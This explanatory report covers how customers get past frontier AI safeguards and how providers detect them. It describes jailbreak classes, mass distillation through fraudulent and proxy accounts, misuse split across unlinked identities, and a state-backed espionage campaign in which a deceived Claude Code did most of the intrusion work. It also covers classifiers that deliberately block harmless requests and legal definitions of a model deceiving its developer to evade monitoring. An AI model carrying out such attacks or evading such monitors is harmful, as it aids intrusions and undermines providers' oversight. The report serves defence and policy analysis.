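# When customers bypass a frontier AI model's safeguards: detection, legal duties and government action against the provider

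## Providers, customers, safeguards and export controls

Companies that sell access to the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, build in safeguards against dangerous uses, but some customers get past them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after the AI company Anthropic released them. The department acted because it had learned that Amazon researchers could prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June.

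### The chain of access

A provider is a company that runs a frontier model and sells access to it. Customers send the model text, called a prompt, over the internet and get an answer back, without receiving a copy of the model. In the simplest case, the customer deals directly with the provider. For example, a subscriber to the Claude.ai website has an account with Anthropic and a contract under its consumer terms.

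Businesses often reach the same model through a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Claude on Bedrock, Google offers it on Google Cloud, and Microsoft offers it on Microsoft Foundry. The customer's contract for the model is usually with Anthropic, so the common term "resellers" is a little misleading for these companies. AWS lists Claude as "sold by Anthropic" in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, and anyone who uses Claude there accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. (AWS sells some other models itself, such as Alibaba's Qwen, so the seller can vary by model on the same service.) Google Cloud likewise tells its customers that Anthropic's terms govern their use of Claude. Microsoft's documentation describes Anthropic as both seller and operator, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026).

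| Route | Contract for the model | Who runs the model | Who bills the customer and holds the cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic (no cloud account) |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Anthropic | Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Microsoft's servers or its own | Microsoft |

The table simplifies slightly, since Google Cloud now also sells a version of Claude that Anthropic manages.

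The cloud company therefore knows the customer best. It holds the account and sends the bill, and Google also asks about the customer's company and intended use before turning on Fable 5. Anthropic traditionally knew much less. Its *Service Specific Terms* state that the technology behind Bedrock and Google's service gives it no access to customers' prompts or answers there. AWS reserves a right to tell a model's provider about a customer's use, but that right does not cover content, according to the copy of its service terms at ConductAtlas.

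With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic can see much more of what cloud customers ask, although the cloud company still holds most of the information about who is asking. Anthropic classes both as "Covered Models", which it considers powerful enough to require keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days to look for misuse. A Bedrock customer must agree to share this data with Anthropic before sending a first prompt, and AWS warned customers that the data would then leave AWS's security boundary. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) notes that the data had stayed inside that boundary for every earlier Claude model on Bedrock. By November 2026 the 30-day rule covered every Fable and Mythos model from 5 to 5.2 on all platforms, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for some business customers.

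Many of these customers sell to customers of their own. A software firm might build a contract-review tool on Claude and sell it to law offices, whose clerks are the end users. Anthropic's August 2025 commercial terms for Bedrock allow this. The clerk deals with the software firm and may have no contract with Anthropic. The firm is responsible for all activity under its account, its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported countries, and Anthropic may suspend the firm for what a single user does. The firm must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its own identity. The clause does not mention the identities of the firm's users, so whether Anthropic could demand their names depends on whether that request would count as reasonable.

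A provider at the top of the chain thus knows less about the people using its model than the companies below it do, but it can still cut off millions of people it cannot name. When Anthropic shut the two models down on 12 June, it asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

### Four ways to get round the rules

A customer can break the terms of use without defeating any safeguard. A firm breaches Anthropic's terms if it resells Claude without approval or uses it to build a competing product, even if every prompt that passes through its account is harmless. Filters for dangerous content will not detect such a breach.

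A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The customer may be a paying subscriber using their real name, and the evidence of the bypass is in the conversation. Some tricks that people call jailbreaks don't fit this definition. For example, Anthropic publishes Claude's standing instructions and doesn't try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal them.

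Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a breach when a competitor does it without permission, by querying the provider's model in bulk. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it based its attributions on internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. Nobody would block that prompt on its own, and the pattern showed only when variations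 of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Finally, customers can hide who they are. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but it found that the three companies had used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. These services spread their traffic across Anthropic's own platform and the third-party clouds, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

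These four kinds of conduct overlap. The distillers also hid their identity and broke the terms, though they had little need to jailbreak anything. The distinctions still matter because a provider that is good at catching one kind can miss another. For example, a filter that checks each request separately may stop a jailbreak but miss a distillation campaign. The June order applied based on nationality, and it shut out foreign customers who had done none of these things.

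### Attackers and security researchers

People who jailbreak models differ more in purpose than in method. Malicious customers want to use what the model produces, while security researchers want to find vulnerabilities first and report them so that the provider can fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are security researchers themselves. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release.

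They complain that the rules barely recognise the difference. Probing a model for harmful answers violates the developers' usage policies whatever the motive, and the legal protections that developers give ordinary security testers may not apply. Reporting jailbreaks is also hard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that offered a concrete way to do it. Both companies' programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks required a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 did not, and anyone could submit to it. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical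 weapon, and received only an automated reply.

The people campaigning for better channels would benefit from them, but the difficulty they describe is real, and it affects providers too. In cybersecurity, a hired tester and a criminal may send the same prompt. Anthropic accepts that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Providers tend not to get this information when access passes through a long chain.

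Amazon has unusually close ties to Anthropic for a company that found a jailbreak. It sells Claude through Bedrock, and it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies the company with computing power, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

### Layers of safeguards, and how far a jailbreak reaches

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects harmful use. Anthropic describes four layers around Fable 5:

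- Access controls determine who gets a model in the first place. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, goes only to approved partners.
- Safety training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
- Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers during use and block those they judge dangerous.
- Offline monitoring looks through stored records afterwards for patterns of misuse.

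Providers combine classifiers, model refusals and usage records because none of these is reliable alone. Engineers call this defence in depth. If an attacker fools the classifier, the model may still refuse the request. If both fail, the attacker still leaves a record, and a provider that finds it can suspend the account.

Classifiers also block harmless requests, and some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably innocent, leaving what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. As a result, a programmer with an ordinary debugging question could receive an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5.

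Because of the buffer, a jailbreak can succeed without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. The user gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but the answer falls within the buffer. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a class of harmful behaviours, so an attacker can move from one task to the next without starting again.

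Writers differ on what counts as a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reserve "universal" for techniques that work consistently "across a wide variety of harmful queries", which could be a stricter test than working across a single class of behaviour. But they do not regard such techniques as rare. One of the two took part in research that tested four frontier models and found dozens or even hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the models by combining simple tricks that were already public. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, but it conceded that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks.

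How serious a jailbreak is depends only partly on its breadth. A narrow jailbreak could expose a single critical flaw in very widely used software, and the draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the June episode allows a higher rating in that case. A broad jailbreak is less serious if it provides only what free tools already offer.

### Export controls

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission, called a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The government can grant a licence, so the requirement is not quite a ban, but exporting without one is an offence. In the June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

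The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian items that also have military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations, and its authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Until June 2026, almost all of its work on AI concerned chips, especially sales of advanced chips to China.

The regulations' definition of "export", reproduced in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". It also covers releasing controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person within the United States. This is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a laboratory in California gives controlled source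 code to a visiting engineer from India, the law treats the code as exported to India. Universities and high-technology research institutions are among the usual applicants for deemed export licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?*.

Most licence requirements are public and apply to every exporter, but an "is informed" letter is a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally involves. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and that they often come before wider public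 restrictions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* confirms that the June order was an "is informed" letter.

The regulations use "foreign person" and "foreign national" as synonyms, as Mondaq notes, and the category covers foreign governments and companies organised abroad as well as individuals. It excludes US citizens (including naturalised ones), lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) and "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees and people with asylum. Location makes no difference, so an American subscriber in Paris is not a foreign national, while a French engineer on a temporary work visa in San Francisco is. The June order applied even to Anthropic's own employees in that position.

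## How providers detect customers who get past safeguards, 2025 to 2026

Software usually flags suspicious use first, and investigators then decide whom to ban. Classifiers check each exchange while the customer is using the model, and other systems later search stored conversations and look for linked accounts. Outside researchers and other companies can also report problems at any point. Almost all the published evidence on how well detection works comes from AI developers.

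### Classifiers during use

A provider can check an exchange by having a second language model read the text. This can double the cost of running the service if the second model is as capable as the first, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A provider can instead use a probe, a tiny classifier that works from the numbers the main model computes internally as it reads and writes. The probe adds very little cost because the model has to compute those numbers anyway.

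Anthropic and Google combine probes with larger classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier. The system then uses both scores to determine whether to block the exchange. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure what it would block. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs. The new one needs about 40 times less computing than the team's baseline, a single large classifier.

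The 0.05% refusal rate is not quite an error rate, because some of the refused queries may have been dangerous and the figure leaves out any dangerous queries that got through. To estimate how many the system missed, the team paid people to attack it. In roughly 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. The result is strong but covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

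Misuse is harder to detect in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. When a probe's result was uncertain, a language model checked the prompt. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and used about one-fiftieth of the computation. Google has since put such probes into Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting.

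The newest measurements come from the AI developer Reflection AI. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on the company's model Beam, using records of long sessions in which the model worked as an agent. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. A general-purpose language model given the same task caught 72.7% of harmful passages. The harmless sessions in this test were difficult to classify, and the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

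At a false-flag rate of 0.56%, a programmer who ran 200 such sessions a year would expect about one false flag. A stricter threshold for flagging cut the rate to 0.09%, but stricter thresholds also let more harmful material through.

The probe slowed the model slightly. With 64 people using the model at once, output fell by 0.6% when the probe ran on its own extra processor. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

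The test probably overstates how well the probe works, for two reasons. First, an AI judge decided which passages counted as harmful, and Alfano and colleagues left out the passages it could not settle. This excluded some borderline requests, which are the main difficulty in cybersecurity. Second, the team replayed recorded attacks that had already got past Beam's other defences, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe. The share of attack attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still succeeded unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours.

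For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted many more false positives. It said at launch that the safeguards sent under 5% of sessions to a weaker model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because one session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report flagged harmless coding requests even more often.

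### Why most flags are false

Banning a harmless customer is much worse than blocking one harmless request, so providers need to know how likely a flagged account is to be abusive. That likelihood depends heavily on how rare abuse is.

Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 is abusive, and that a detector flags 99% of abusive accounts and 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are only illustrative. A provider with a million accounts would get the following result:

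| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 | 989,902 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags, just under 1%, are correct. A provider that banned every flagged account would lose about 101 harmless customers for each abuser it removed. Catching the last abusive account would barely change this ratio. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would help much more, because about half of the flags would then be correct.

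Checking the flagged accounts again can have the same effect. If human reviewers also catch 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones, about 98 abusive accounts and 100 harmless ones remain flagged. Another check of the same quality would leave 97 abusive accounts and one harmless account.

This arithmetic holds only if the checks make independent mistakes. A reviewer who reads only the same ambiguous message as the classifier may well make the same mistake. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the errors of their probe and a text classifier than between the errors of two text classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with a text classifier worked. Investigators likewise gain most from evidence outside the flagged conversation, such as the customer's other conversations, payment details and connections to other accounts.

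### Stored conversations and linked accounts

Some misuse looks harmless one request at a time. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic's help page on its 30-day retention rule, gives state espionage and data extortion as examples. Anthropic's classifiers have to compare many requests to detect such campaigns, so the company has to keep the requests for a while.

Staff cannot normally read the conversations stored under this rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged possible harm. A log records each access, and the reviewers cannot alter it.

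An attacker with many accounts can keep the activity on each one unremarkable. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a business customer could easily exceed. Investigators therefore look for signs that accounts are linked. Anthropic found that accounts in the DeepSeek campaign had the same payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. It then used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Similar metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

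Linking accounts also helps against proxy networks, which replace banned accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the traffic first, so that it can act against the whole network. It can also demand proof of identity when it suspects that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country.

Linking accounts fails if the attacker leaves no evidence connecting them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that monitoring cannot reliably stop misuse split across unconnected accounts without also blocking many harmless users. They suggest that providers need additional evidence or constraints, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for creating new ones.

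### Reports from outside

Providers also learn about bypasses from people who find them. Anthropic takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for security researchers. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Stored conversations reveal a weakness only after someone has tried to misuse it, but a researcher can report it before then.

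Other companies can give a provider information that it cannot see on its own service, as they did with the distillers. Providers also warn other companies. When Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used several companies' models, it told the other AI developers and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps evaded app store review.

Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, and to share its threat reports before publication. This commitment is voluntary and separate from the legal reporting duties.

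### Espionage with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group breaking into computer networks with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs with little supervision. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

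The attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and their individual requests looked legitimate. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and started work on systems to catch automated attacks earlier.

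Anthropic's report does not include a start date, so the most important delay, between the campaign's start and its detection, is unknown. The ten days run only from detection to the end of the investigation. Before it was detected, the group had enough time to launch attacks on several targets at once.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case in which criminals used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. (An access key is a password that lets a company's software use the model.) Anthropic suspects the criminals, who stole keys during several break-ins, of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group. A stolen key is difficult to spot because the account, payment details and customer's identity are all genuine, and only the way the key is used changes.

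### The distillation campaigns

In February, Anthropic disclosed 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges that it linked to three Chinese companies. By September it had detected further campaigns by those three and by four other Chinese companies, and some of the new campaigns were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
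| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| SenseTime | None | No total given |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Distillation may well have grown a great deal, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding it, and the two disclosures are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Anthropic strengthened its distillation classifiers when it launched Fable 5 in June, in the middle of the period that the September figures cover.

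Anthropic detected MiniMax's first campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. The campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans, which helped Anthropic confirm who was responsible. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Banning accounts did not stop Alibaba's campaign. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some accounts in the campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so sharing an account network does not prove that two users work for the same company.

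After the February campaigns, Anthropic gave technical details to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. Later, it began to limit what a distiller can gain from each answer. For example, Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model.

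### An influence operation found by OpenAI

OpenAI found an influence operation partly because a user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about it. The user, who was associated with Chinese law enforcement, also asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, which the model refused to do. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) recounts that the status reports covered a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI inferred from them a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

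OpenAI then searched the public internet and found activity aimed at critics inside and outside China that was consistent with some of the tactics in the reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) presents this as corroboration. The activity is good evidence that the operation existed, but much weaker evidence of its size, since an official may exaggerate figures and claims in a status report.

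The refusal worked as intended, but the operation had other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which summarizes the same findings, notes that the operator used more than one AI model. A user refused by one provider may therefore just switch to another.

The February report also covers a romance scam run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned a network of accounts in that case. In another scam linked to Cambodia, OpenAI banned the accounts and passed identifying details to other companies and the authorities. The scammers' messages suggested hundreds of targets and some losses of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

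### What a provider cannot see

Conversations on cloud services are one gap in detection. Under Anthropic's traditional terms, the company would see only part of a campaign that moved from Anthropic's own platform to Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Moonshot's first campaign used several kinds of access, which Anthropic found made it harder to recognise as a single operation.

Some businesses also have zero data retention, which means the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but the provider can't compare exchanges later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that its existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. OpenAI does keep images flagged as ones that may show child sexual abuse for review, and it must report apparent cases by law. Anthropic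 has found researchers linked to state institutions abusing zero retention in work with possible military uses, though most of the activity it found in that investigation was ordinary civilian science.

The people behind a customer's product can be even harder to see. The fake dating apps held conversations with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026, using more than 4,700 invented personalities. The developer's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. Users thought they were talking to real people, but no single exchange showed the deception or how the app charged for messages. Most of the accounts came from Chinese proxy networks. Anthropic notes that its general checks for account fraud often catch such accounts, so account data can expose an operation whose conversations look normal.

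Moonshot hid its users more thoroughly. Over ten days, it forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers thought Moonshot's model Kimi was answering. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about a single person. Checking the account holder's identity would have revealed nothing about this customer.

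Each provider sees only its own part of an operation that uses several companies' models. Zhipu tried to extract Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model. Anthropic saw Zhipu employees choose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. This is unusually direct evidence that strong safeguards deter attackers, who then turn to models they think are less protected.

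### The 30-day retention rule

Anthropic introduced its retention rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 to close some of these gaps. The rule affected businesses with zero retention, which had to give that up to use the new models. Nothing changed for ordinary subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Each platform applied the rule differently:

- On Anthropic's own platform, a business could turn on retention for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others.
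- On Amazon Bedrock, the customer had to change its settings. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock blocks any request to a model that requires retention if the account or project is set to zero retention.
- Google Cloud customers also had to enable retention.
- On Microsoft Foundry the setting covers a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with zero retention needed a separate subscription for the new models.

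Where the data goes seems to have changed since June. InfoQ reported that at launch, Bedrock customers' data had to go to Anthropic, where staff could review it. According to the version of Anthropic's help page that covers the later 5.2 models, retained data stays in AWS for Bedrock customers and in Google's cloud for Google customers. The page makes no such statement about Foundry.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic admitted that its data retention policy "carries real costs for us with customers". *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms were among the businesses that could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff. Some of the difficulty was administrative, because a company that lets another firm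 store its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Some information, such as privileged legal documents, is also subject to strict rules about who may read it.

In August, OpenAI offered these businesses an alternative, which it was still testing with early customers. Its Private Safety Processing system looks for patterns across a customer's interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Staff receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem, and the customer decides whether to share more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's rule.

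Anthropic changed course in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated checks search recent traffic for serious misuse and stolen passwords or keys, and send warnings to the customer. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 businesses, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. The system is free, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud company for storage.

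This should work well against stolen keys and rogue employees, since an honest customer wants to know about both. It offers less protection if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the people responsible, so much depends on which customers Anthropic accepts. Anthropic also decided to give eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, which reopened the gap that the June rule was meant to close for those customers.

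### The cases nobody finds

Public reports describe only misuse that somebody noticed. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that its automated systems and investigators had found and that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Readers cannot tell from this number how many similar accounts Anthropic missed. A provider with poor detection could report fewer incidents than one with excellent detection, and so look safer.

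Repetitive, high-volume campaigns leave more evidence than an attacker who asks a few well-chosen questions, so large campaigns are probably overrepresented among detected cases, as are careless attackers. Anthropic's published examples are also not typical of the cases it detects, because it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may be the reason, and Zhipu's retreat from Fable 5 supports that explanation. Limited access may also have contributed. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that time, and Mythos models were open only to approved organisations. Some misuse of these models may also have gone unnoticed.

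Researchers can measure how many attacks a detector misses when they supply the attacks themselves, as Alfano and colleagues did by replaying known attacks against their probe. Nobody has a complete list of real customers' attacks to compare with the detections.

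## What laws require of a provider when safeguards fail, 2025 to 2026

A provider that discovers a jailbreak usually has no legal duty to report it. In December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force on the most powerful models, New York's was weeks from taking effect, and Illinois had passed one that applies from 2028. All four laws require providers to report certain incidents, mostly those that have already caused serious harm. The US federal government relied mainly on voluntary cooperation.

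### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. It covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, are classed as "large" developers and have heavier duties. A cloud company that only resells another company's model has no reporting duty for that model.

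A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gets into, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
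- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Misuse by customers would normally have to fit the second kind, which has a very high threshold. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

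The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code would probably not have qualified, because people directed it and Anthropic did not report damage anywhere near $1 billion. Distillation would not qualify either, because the distiller collects the model's answers without accessing its weights.

SB 53 requires a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. This requirement applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so a provider that finds a customer planning an attack may have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone.

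A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The same penalty applies if the developer fails to follow its own safety framework, which it must publish to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. For jailbreaks, this may matter more than the reporting duty, because a company that promised a particular safeguard and failed to maintain it could break the law even if nobody was hurt. But companies write these frameworks themselves, so they can reduce their legal risk somewhat by promising less.

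The public cannot obtain the incident reports through California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised, combined information. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has almost the same definitions as SB 53, including the four kinds of critical safety incident.

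New York's law differs from California's mainly in its deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Hochul had proposed 15 days, as in California, but legislative leaders secured the shorter limit, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Route Fifty interprets California's law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. Suppose a provider finds strong evidence on a Monday that its model contributed to a mass-casualty attack, and confirms this three weeks later. In New York, the report would be due by Thursday of the first week, while in California, on that interpretation, the 15 days would start only at confirmation.

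Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The office can also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, without another vote in the legislature.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in mid-2026. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. These incidents include the same four broad types, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Large developers' duties begin on 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*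 (2026) explains.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. California can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 targeted state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome and raised the possibility of using federal funding as leverage against states, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order mainly creates pressure and a risk of lawsuits. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) found it unclear in August 2026 how far the option of following federal standards would protect the state laws from challenge.

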